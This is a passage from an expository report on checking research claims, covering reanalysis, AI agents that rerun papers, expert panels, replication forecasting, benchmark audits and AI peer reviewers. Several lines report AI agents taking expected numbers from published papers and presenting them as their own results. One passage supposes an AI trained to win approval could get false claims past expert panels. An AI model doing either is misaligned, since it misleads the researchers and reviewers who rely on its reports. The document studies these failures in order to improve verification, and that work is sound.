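Reanalysis of old data has a higher success rate than replication with new data, since it keeps much of the original study in place. For *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) organised teams to recheck 110 papers from leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. The teams reproduced 85% of the claims. When they tried other reasonable analyses, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. That share was 78% when they changed the control variables, 64% when they changed which observations to include, and 45% when they changed how to measure the outcome.

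Teams with more coding experience found lower rates of robustness, probably because they were better at finding weak points. If so, 72% is too high. Some reanalyses also added new data, and 87% of significant estimates held up. That figure is not directly comparable with SCORE's 49%, because the new data could be a later wave of the same survey, with the same questions and flaws. SCORE left 27 replications out of its main results because they mixed new data with old.

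For SCORE, at least five analysts independently reanalyzed each of 100 papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 74% of the analyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% found nearly the same effect size. The main obstacle to simple reproduction was missing material, with data available for only 24% of 600 papers. Teams precisely reproduced 77% of papers when they had both data and code, but only 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

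*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that teams could fully reproduce 58% of 64 recent psychology articles from the authors' final dataset but only 28% from the raw data. Many errors can enter while the raw data are being cleaned, and a check that starts from the final dataset cannot detect them.

Findings in laboratory biology replicate no better than those in social science. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021 after eight years, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. The papers did not describe any of these experiments in enough detail to repeat it without further information. The project completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Among effects that were originally positive, 40% of the replications succeeded on at least three of five criteria, and the median effect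 was 85% smaller than in the originals. AI scientists could solve the problem of missing detail by recording every step they take, but someone would still have to do the laboratory work to repeat their experiments.

### A randomised comparison of people and AI

Reanalysis takes skilled people many hours, so it is an obvious job to give to AI. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of whether AI helps. At seven events between February and November 2024, they assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and run two robustness checks. The organisers already knew of errors in the papers but had not made them public.

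Some teams worked without AI, and others used ChatGPT (GPT-4 or GPT-4o) however they liked. The AI-led teams had to rely on ChatGPT for the reasoning. Their members could not read the paper or look at the data and code themselves, and mostly passed files and error messages back and forth.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
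| Minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

AI assistance brought no measurable advantage on any of these tasks. People in the assisted teams said afterwards that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but they were no faster than the teams without AI. They also found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect the paper's claims. The differences in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

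The trial doesn't establish why assisted teams found fewer major errors. They may have read the code less carefully because ChatGPT was reading it too. The advantage of working without AI was concentrated among teams that used the statistics program Stata, which suggests that the particular papers or people involved may have affected the result. No group did well, and on average teams missed about 85% of the errors that the organisers knew about.

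Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues describe the 37% as a lower bound on what AI could do. ChatGPT in 2024 was a chat program that sometimes lost track of long files, and its operators could not step in when it misunderstood a paper. The trial is good evidence about those models in that set-up, but provides little evidence of how well an AI can rerun code at the end of 2026. The finding about assisted teams may stay relevant for longer, since better models could make people even less inclined to read the code themselves.

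### What newer agents can rerun

In 2025 AI agents were still poor at judging the reproducibility of social science papers. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) reports that the best existing agent chose the correct rating on a four-point scale 21.4% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. A purpose-built agent reached 36.6%.

A year later, rerunning code had become almost routine. Xu and Yang built a workflow in which Claude decides what to run and how to handle crashes, while ordinary programs calculate every number. They applied it to 384 political science papers published between 2010 and 2025. Of these, 109 had no files to run and 24 had restricted data. The workflow fully reproduced 237 of the other 251 (94%), typically in under ten minutes each. Xu and Yang estimate that the share of all such papers that can be reproduced rose from 30% to 80% after the journals began requiring authors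 to share their materials. That requirement did more for reproduction than a better agent could have, because an agent can't run code that authors haven't shared.

Their standard for success has two weaknesses. The workflow counted ten studies as fully reproducible after repairing coding errors in them. It also compared only the estimates and not the standard errors, which determine whether an estimate is significant, so a paper could pass with incorrect standard errors.

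*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 221 results from 54 papers. People had first confirmed which results could be reproduced from the available files, so failures could be attributed to the agent. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced 93% of the results, including every result in 78% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3, reproduced 62% of the results, including every result in 36% of the papers. Many of its failures occurred because it could not get old code to run.

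Ten of the results could not be reproduced because data or code were missing. Both agents recognised all ten when they had only the files. When Alizadeh and colleagues also gave them the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these ten fell to 63%, because it sometimes took the expected numbers from the paper and reported them as its own. Codex's accuracy fell to 90%. When asked to look for results close to the published ones, Claude Code scored 70% and Codex 60%. The paper made the agents slightly more accurate on the other tasks, so someone who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that showing it to them helped. It is safer to hide the published results from the agent and have a separate program compare them with the agent's results.

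Newer agents also look for errors. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) reports running a workflow on 4,452 sets of files from five economics journals and flagging discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy in an appendix need not affect any conclusion, but someone still has to sort thousands of flags.

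*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors in policy papers AI checkers detect. On a test with one error per paper, the best models caught about 30% in early 2025 and 99% in July 2026. Teams in the 2024 trial caught 15%. The tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between 15% and 99% is large. The 99% figure covers only kinds of errors that the researchers had already catalogued, and it doesn't measure how many of a checker's warnings are false alarms.

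The same two researchers used an AI checker to examine 1,000 economics papers that AI agents had written. It found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842, according to a report in *The Economist* quoted by Cowen (2026) in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. In a separate check, several AI models and a human reviewer examined 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals and found a grave error in one in ten. The two checks used different methods, and the journals had already filtered the human papers. Still, a gap this large makes it hard to trust an unchecked AI paper as much as a published one.

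### Harder tests for agents

Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet left out rows of data, an error that writing new code would have caught but rerunning the original code would not. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can write such code. The agents received the data and a description of the methods from 48 papers, but not the original code or any results. In earlier versions of the test, agents could see the results and often copied them.

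The agents got the direction of an effect right for 75% to 91% of the estimates they produced, but guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68%. The size of the estimates is more informative. For the best agent, running GPT-5.4, more than 80% of estimates fell within the original's margin of error.

Mismatches are hard to interpret. In one paper's data, political parties were coded as numbers with no key. One agent assumed that the Democrats were party 100, and another correctly assumed that they were party 200. An AI that traced the mismatches attributed them most often to vague or inaccurate descriptions in the papers, although human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 causes they checked. The agents were also inconsistent. When Kohler and colleagues reran two of their set-ups on 20 papers, at least a quarter of the estimates differed between runs by more than the original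 margin of error. A mismatch is therefore a reason for a person to look at the code, but it is good evidence of a mistake only when several runs agree.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could distinguish claims that replicate from claims that don't. It used 39 claims from SCORE, of which human teams had replicated 20 and failed to replicate 19. Agents received the data for the replication and, in the main test, code for analysing it. GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team for 30 of the 39 claims (77%). GPT-4o, an older model, did so for 62%, and GPT-5-mini did no better than chance.

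For agents given the right data and code, 77% is a modest score. SCORE's human forecasters did about as well without any new data. Agreement fell further when the agents had to write the code themselves. They were worst at finding data. GPT-5 found everything it needed for only three of the 19 claims for which suitable data existed online. Current models would probably do better, especially at running the analysis, but getting the data is the hard part. An agent that can analyse any dataset in ten minutes still can't replicate a claim if it can't find new data or if nobody has collected any.

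Developers have begun to train agents for this kind of work. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes Faraday, a fairly small model that outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating papers it had not trained on. An automatic judge supplied the reward during training. The judge's scores agreed with human assessments, but training may not have removed errors that the judge couldn't detect.

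### Errors that survive a rerun

Brodeur and Barbarioli want journals to run AI agents on every paper at publication and mark the results with green, amber or red badges. A green badge would mean the agents' output fully agrees with the paper. Reinhart and Rogoff's average would have received one for its arithmetic, because the spreadsheet did return −0.1%. The proposal allows for this by assigning separate agents to look for coding errors and to test other analyses. Readers would need to see which of these checks a badge covers, because each check catches different problems.

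| Error | Rerun the code | Write new code for the same data | Try other reasonable analyses | Use new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the paper doesn't match the output | Exposes it | Exposes it | Usually exposes it | May expose it |
| Mistake in the code, such as missing rows | Repeats it | Exposes it | Exposes it if the analyst writes new code | Repeats it if the team reuses the code |
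| Result that depends on one choice, such as the weighting | Repeats it | Repeats it if the paper describes the choice | Exposes it | May expose it |
| Best of many analyses | Repeats it | Repeats it | May expose it | Usually exposes it |
| Bad source data, such as borrowed death rates | Repeats it | Repeats it | Repeats it unless someone checks the sources | Exposes it if the new source is independent |
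| Wrong cause | Repeats it | Repeats it | May expose it | Repeats it if the same cause is at work |

AI agents have made the checks in the first column very cheap and are making those in the second and third affordable. This helps with AI-written research, where coding errors are common and an agent may have tried many analyses before reporting one. A journal could reject many bad papers this way for a few dollars each, while a human reproduction costs hundreds.

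The last three rows are harder to automate because the information they require is often not in the files. Albouy had to consult colonial sources to find out where the death rates came from. In the bus-pass example, the data might contain no sign of the warehouse, and a second city would help only if no large employer had opened there in the same year.

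## Expert panels and peer review

Journals and funders ask specialists to judge claims, partly because a specialist may know something relevant that the submitted files leave out. An expert panel costs far less than most experiments and can consider questions beyond the data, such as whether a result matters. But the panel's verdict depends on what its members happen to know and on how the organisers collect their opinions.

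### What experts add by reading

Experts can notice an assumption that everyone involved in a study took for granted. Outside chemists found such an assumption in the A-Lab's work on its compounds by reviewing only the published results.

Experts can also recognise when a finding is not new. Steven O'Reilly could object without doing any experiments that Co-Scientist's liver drugs were already well known. Experts can also ask whether a mechanism is plausible. If an AI reports that an antibody works by switching off a gene inside the cell nucleus, a biologist would ask how the antibody got there, since antibodies rarely enter cells.

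Experts' knowledge of the literature has gaps. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, asked the researchers behind eight projects to list the most important earlier papers, and ran the same search with three AI models from mid-2025. With ChatGPT Deep Research, 53% of the combined list came only from the experts. Another 36% were papers that the experts had left out but judged relevant when they saw them. The overlap between the experts' list and the model's was under 6% for every model. That figure is a little too low, because a paper counted as a match only if both lists also put it in the same category, such as "review" or "recent". The experts were graduate students and postdocs, one per project, and a senior panel might have missed less. Still, if an expert doesn't recognise a claim, that is only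 weak evidence that it is new.

Judgements about mechanisms can also mislead. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move, and many geologists rejected the idea for decades, partly because he couldn't name a force strong enough to move them. They were right that the forces he suggested were too weak, but the continents do move.

### How to run a panel

Suppose five experts judge a claim and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If four of them defer to the most senior member, the panel is right 70% of the time, no better than that person alone.

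Experts who never speak to each other can still share errors, because they read the same textbooks. When experts estimate a number and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then

n experts are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, ten experts provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and adding more experts can't raise that number above 3.3. An eleventh specialist from the same field therefore adds very little, and someone from a neighbouring field may add more.

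Discussion among panel members spreads useful facts, but also the opinions of confident members. The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is meant to spread the facts without the undue influence. Each member makes a private estimate, sees and discusses the others' estimates, and then makes a second private one. The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically. The repliCATS project used this method in all five studies in *repliCATS-SCORE*, a dataset of predictions about published social science.

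Blinding hides who wrote a paper, so reviewers can't favour a famous laboratory or mark down an AI, though they may guess from the style.

Organisers can also reward honest forecasts by using the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An expert who believes that a claim has a 70% chance of replicating can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying 100%. Over many claims, organisers can also use the scores to identify the experts whose forecasts deserve more weight.

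When no outcome is available, organisers can at least measure whether experts agree, though raw agreement can mislead because raters sometimes agree by chance. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which scientists rated comments that human and AI reviewers had made on papers from Nature-family journals. Two scientists rated each of 908 comments, and they agreed 86% of the time on whether the comment was correct. But if both had called 89% of the comments correct at random, they would still have agreed 80% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much raters improve on chance, from 0 for no improvement to 1 for perfect agreement, and their kappa was 0.28. Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree if one answer dominates, and an index designed for such cases gave 0.82. The scientists agreed on how significant a comment was 60% of the time, with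 three options to choose from.

Experts find it hard to agree on overall verdicts, even in a narrow field. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares experts' ratings of papers on whether microbes cause cancer. The experts mostly agreed on multiple-choice questions about each paper, but on the rating scales they disagreed completely in 19 of 96 cases, five of which concerned how reliable a paper was.

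### Peer review as a lottery

Peer review is the most common form of expert panel. The NeurIPS conference tested its consistency in 2014 and 2021 by sending a set of papers to two separate committees. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

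These two figures are consistent. Suppose each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and 12 of the papers are on both lists. The committees then disagree about 26 papers, and each rejects about half of what the other accepted. If both had chosen at random, their lists would have shared about six papers. Reviewers at such conferences therefore do better than chance, but an acceptance is only weak evidence of a particular paper's quality.

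Reviewers can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may value different things. They also check less than outsiders may assume. NeurIPS tells them to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line.

### Forecasting which claims replicate

Experts can compare their judgements with replication results. The SCORE programme replicated claims, about half of which held up, and asked people to predict the results. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* describes two forecasting methods that researchers applied to 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, participants traded contracts whose value depended on whether a claim replicated, so the price served as a forecast. The repliCATS groups used the IDEA protocol.

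The researchers tested both methods on 37 replications. The markets classified 73% of the claims correctly and repliCATS 68%, a difference of about two claims. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, each method assigned a higher probability to the one that replicated 76% of the time. With so few claims, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

The probability that a claim approved by a panel is true depends on the base rate, which is the share of reviewed claims that are true. If a panel approves 73% of true claims and 27% of false ones, 73% of the approved claims are true when the base rate is 50%, but only 12% when it is 5%.

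Experience doesn't clearly help with this task. In a similar exercise on research from the COVID-19 pandemic, beginners classified 69% of claims correctly and more experienced participants 61%, but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

Forecasting whether a study will replicate is a poor substitute for replicating it. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and replication results, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. It concludes that researchers learn much more from running a replication than from predicting its result.

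SCORE's automated forecasters did worse than its human forecasters. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* describes three AI systems that reproduced the general spread of human forecasts but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Brian Nosek, one of SCORE's leaders, told The New York Times (2026) that such systems would have to become much more accurate before anyone could use them alone.

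Newer programs have done better, though not consistently. The Center for Open Science ran a public competition, and its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares the three rounds. A program that always answers "50%" gets a Brier score of 0.25, so a useful forecaster has to score lower.

| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top-rated fifth minus bottom-rated fifth |
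|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

The third round used claims about health behaviour instead of SCORE's claims, and fewer of them replicated than in the data the teams had trained on. A panel or program that has learned the usual success rate in one field can be overconfident in another. The results also include only each team's best set of predictions, which the organisers identified after they knew the outcomes, so they somewhat overstate the programs' accuracy.

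The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* states that programs need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a practical way to evaluate research. People and programs assessed different sets of claims, so these tests don't show which would do better today. They may do best together. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that markets with both human and artificial traders mostly matched or beat markets with only artificial traders.

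### AI papers in front of reviewers

Some developers have tested their AI scientists by submitting papers for peer review. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers by The AI Scientist v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. This was a milestone, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one would be accepted was 97%.

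Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. That is a much harder test, although people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one of 20 will be accepted 88% of the time.

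In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues had an AI agent's papers reviewed by researchers who had spent months on the same questions. A conference reviewer, by comparison, may spend only a few hours on a paper and know little about its exact topic. Kirgis's team gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how a model that analyses tables could detect that new data differ from what it has seen before. Researchers from the original teams reviewed the agent's papers on a scale from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept"), and gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1.

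The judges had to know the subject to raise their objections. Viet Nguyen pointed out that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. He called this "a huge leap". David Africa found the choice of experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had settled on it after seeing results. The agents' literature reviews impressed both judges, and each paper contained a minor finding that interested them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

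The judges knew that an AI had written the papers, already had their own answers to the questions, and had co-authored the study. Any of this could have made them harsher. The scores are so low that a modest bias would not change the verdict. It could in a closer case, because an expert who has solved a problem one way may undervalue a better solution that looks different. Each review also took days, which is one reason the study covers only two papers.

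### Where Kosmos was right and wrong

An overall score can hide which parts of a report deserve trust. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had outside scientists judge 102 individual statements from three reports by Kosmos, an AI scientist that Edison Scientific built to analyse datasets and read related papers. The scientists didn't see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited. They had to repeat an analysis themselves or find support in the literature, so the evaluation involved some reanalysis as well as expert judgement. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

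| Kind of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The interpretations were the least accurate, probably because Kosmos tended to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important. There were only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Interpretations are what readers usually take away from a report, and they are the hardest statements to check by running code.

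Each discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims. At an accuracy of 79%, about five would be wrong, and someone with the right expertise has to work out whether the conclusion holds without them. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and significant. The ratings apply to the November 2025 version. Edison has since rebuilt the system, as White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *How We Built Kosmos*.

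### When the answer key is wrong

To avoid the cost of a panel, researchers often have experts write questions and answers once, then use a program to grade every model against them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) showed that this can go badly wrong. Leading models scored low on several physics benchmarks, yet physicists who used the models found them very capable. Ansari and colleagues asked physicists to find out why the graders had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to 250 questions from four benchmarks.

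| Reason for the rejection | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question or the reference answer was faulty | 143 (57%) |
| The model was right but the grader didn't recognise its answer | 95 (38%) |
| The model was wrong | 12 (5%) |

One grader gave the model no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is equal to it. Another question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector but gave neither the distance nor the speed. The model replied that the information was insufficient and was marked wrong because the answer key gave 33 nanoseconds.

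Finding these errors took 446 reviews by PhD students in physics. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and gave the same reason for the rejection only 71% of the time, so a third person settled the other 56. Most of those disputes were about whether to blame the question or the grader, but in 22 of them one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't.

Checking CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, took even more effort because its official answers are secret and specialists had to solve the problems themselves. They found faults in 21 of the 56 problems they examined. The team didn't have enough people with the right expertise to examine the other 14. GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 32% on the full benchmark and scored 87.5% on the 54 problems that the specialists kept, many of them after repairs.

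The audit has its own bias. On the four benchmarks in the table, the physicists reviewed only rejected answers, so they would not have found wrong answers that the graders had accepted. The students also saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, which may have inclined them to side with the model. Neither problem affects cases like the rope tension, which anyone can confirm with algebra. But on subtle problems, reading a fluent solution first may make its errors harder for a reviewer to notice.

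### Rationing expert attention

Researchers worldwide published just under 4 million works in 2000 and over 10 million in 2024, according to the Center for Open Science, and the number of reviewers has not kept pace. If AI scientists add many more papers, most will never reach a qualified reader unless something filters them first.

A filter can make two kinds of mistake, and they are not equally serious. If it passes a bad claim, an expert wastes some time. If it rejects a good one, a discovery may be lost. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore fix the share of valid solutions that the filter may wrongly reject, for instance at 5%, and then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. If p is the share of candidates that are valid, c the share of invalid ones that the filter catches, and m the share of valid ones that it loses,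 then

expert reviews per valid solution kept = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) ÷ (p(1 − m))

The OSVerify method relies on the idea that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one. One AI model splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each part and in the whole. A second step classifies each suspected error separately as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The model repeats this classification 16 times. If the share of "serious" verdicts for any one error exceeds a threshold, OSVerify rejects the solution. Otherwise, the solution goes to an expert.

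Nie and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with known solutions. They used fairly weak models to imitate a future in which the problems are too hard for the AI checking them. OSVerify left experts with an average of 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than asking the same model for repeated verdicts on the whole solution, and 57% fewer after extra training. The table applies the formula to the results of one model, gpt-oss-120b, assuming that 5% of candidates are valid and the filter may lose 5% of those.

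| Filter | Reviews per valid solution, competition problems | Reviews per valid solution, research problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Repeated verdicts on the whole solution | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with extra training | 3.1 | 8.5 |

These savings are large, but smaller on research problems, where experts need the help most. Nie and colleagues also measured performance on the same valid solutions they used to set the threshold, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. Someone filtering new claims would have to set the threshold from older claims, which may not resemble the new ones. Such a filter might discard an unusual but correct argument.

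With stronger models, OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it examined, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revisions.

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where an invalid proof has an error or a gap in its text. The report on the bus passes might have no incorrect sentences, since its fault is that it never mentions the warehouse. A filter that searches the text could pass it every time. The method should transfer best to faults that are visible in the text, such as a conclusion too strong for its data.

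### If the AI surpasses the experts

Nie and colleagues argue that expert review remains essential wherever no reliable automatic test exists. The physics audit supports them, because a program that compares answers with a key can't detect errors in the key. People also have to decide what a claim should mean and how much evidence is enough. Even if a perfect test showed that a drug lowers blood pressure by two points, people would still have to judge whether that reduction is worth the side effects.

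There is also a good case that expert judgement will be the first check to fail. An expert's verdict depends on what the expert understands, whereas a binding assay works equally well whether or not anyone understands the protein. Suppose an AI's arguments become so difficult that a panel approves 60% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. If 5% of all the claims are true, then only 5% of the approved claims are true. If developers have also trained the AI to win approval, false claims might pass more often than true ones, and approval would then be evidence against a claim.

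The evidence so far is mixed. In the physics audit, a model was often right when the experts' answer key was wrong, and reviewers with years of training disagreed about problems that were supposed to have one definite answer. But those exercises had short answers. Ansari and colleagues also tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents didn't fully solve any of them. Specialists could easily see faults in the two papers that Kirgis's agents wrote in mid-2026. Experts may therefore lose the ability to check a calculation well before they lose the ability to judge a research project.

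These arguments are mostly about different questions. A panel that can't follow a derivation may still be able to judge whether the claim matters and whether a proposed experiment would distinguish it from a rival explanation. But panels will sometimes fail to see why a result matters because they don't understand it.

Organisers can test whether a panel still knows enough to be useful by asking it to predict the results of AI-proposed experiments that are already under way, then scoring the predictions when the results arrive. If the panel's predictions are no better than the base rate, its approval of similar claims adds no information, however senior its members are.

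## Adversarial review and debate

A panel that can no longer judge a whole claim may still be able to judge one objection to it. Adversarial review relies on this. Once a critic has raised an objection, everyone else only has to decide whether it is right and whether it matters.

### When one flaw is enough

Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 200 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, and it breaks exactly one of them. An organiser who checks the requirements in random order must check 190 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the problem. If a critic points out that Dr Lee is speaking in two rooms at 3 p.m., the organiser needs to look at only two entries to confirm this.

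Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use a similar schedule to work out when several small checks are safer than one judgement of the whole. Another of their examples is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 100-by-100 tables of numbers takes a million multiplications, and a person who repeats them all to check the answer will probably make a mistake. Freivalds' test, a randomised shortcut, takes about 30,000 operations per run and misses a wrong answer at most half the time, so five runs miss it at most once in 32.

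Splitting a claim into small steps helps only if each step becomes much easier to check, because the reviewer can make a mistake at every step. If a reviewer wrongly fails 2% of sound steps and rejects a claim at the first failure, a claim with 50 steps, all sound, passes only 36% of the time.

Finding a flaw is not always the easier job. An omission, such as the missing warehouse in the bus-pass report, gives a critic no false sentence to point to. An objection can also be as hard to assess as the claim itself. If a critic complains that the analysis should have grouped workers by district, a city councillor can't tell whether that matters. Judges can also lose context when they see only part of an argument. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw a single step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and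 their combined verdicts were unreliable.

### Rivals who agree on a test

Human scientists who support rival theories sometimes test them in an *adversarial collaboration*, where they agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory.

Consciousness researchers ran one of the largest adversarial collaborations. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, playing a central part. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories registered their predictions, and a group of laboratories called the Cogitate Consortium tested them by recording the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images.

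The consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025, and both theories had failed important predictions. Integrated information theory required areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronised for as long as people saw an image, but they did not. Workspace theory required a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the image disappeared, which was generally absent. Neither side gave up its theory. The agreement had stopped them from choosing a convenient test afterwards, but a supporter could still blame a failed prediction on the instruments or on a secondary assumption.

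A smaller collaboration made more progress. Daniel Kahneman had reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth that it keeps rising. They reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and in 2023 they agreed that happiness levels off only among the least happy people. Their dispute was easier to resolve because it was about a pattern in data they both accepted.

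Two AI systems could draft an agreement of this kind in minutes, but someone would still have to run the test.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

An AI reviewer can look for flaws in every paper a journal receives. To measure how many it misses, researchers need papers with known errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) made four copies each of 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, leaving one copy of each preprint unchanged. They added four errors to each of the others: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one more general error, such as a mismatch between methods and results.

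The errors ranged from subtle ones, such as flipping the sign of a minor term, to blatant ones, such as reversing the conclusion of a cited paper or making percentages add up to more than 100. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so the total was 357.

Twelve systems then reviewed the papers. Three models each used two prompts, one a single sentence asking for a referee report and the other a 978-line set of instructions. The coding agent Claude Code also used both prompts. The other four systems were three publicly available reviewers and the team's own system, Skepthical, which must look up cited papers and use software to check mathematics and numbers. The table gives the share of errors that six of the systems found, broken down by type for astrophysics.

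| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All, astrophysics | All, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
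| Claude Code, long prompt | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% | 76.7% |

With the same one-sentence prompt, the best and worst of the three frontier models differed by 49 percentage points on astrophysics and 53 on machine learning. The long prompt cut the gap to 24 and 30 points. A reader who learns only that a paper "passed AI review" therefore knows very little about how well it was checked. Two small models trained specifically to review machine learning papers found under 3% of the errors, even in that field.

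Citation errors were the hardest to find in astrophysics. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, whereas Skepthical was required to. Skepthical's advantage in finding these errors disappeared in machine learning, where GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 58% of them without looking anything up, probably because its training data covered the literature. Requiring models to look up citations is likely to help most in fields that their training data covers less well.

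On the untouched copies, fewer than 10% of most systems' complaints were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the frontier systems, 30% of these were false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine learning papers, compared with 3% of general complaints.

Skepthical produced 106 criticisms of the 15 astrophysics papers without planted errors, and only about three were clearly false. Some of the others were ambiguous, but ordinary papers evidently contain many small faults. Unlike a proof, which one wrong step can invalidate, an empirical paper can contain several mistakes and still be right about its main claim. A useful critic therefore has to judge which faults matter, and the audit did not test that.

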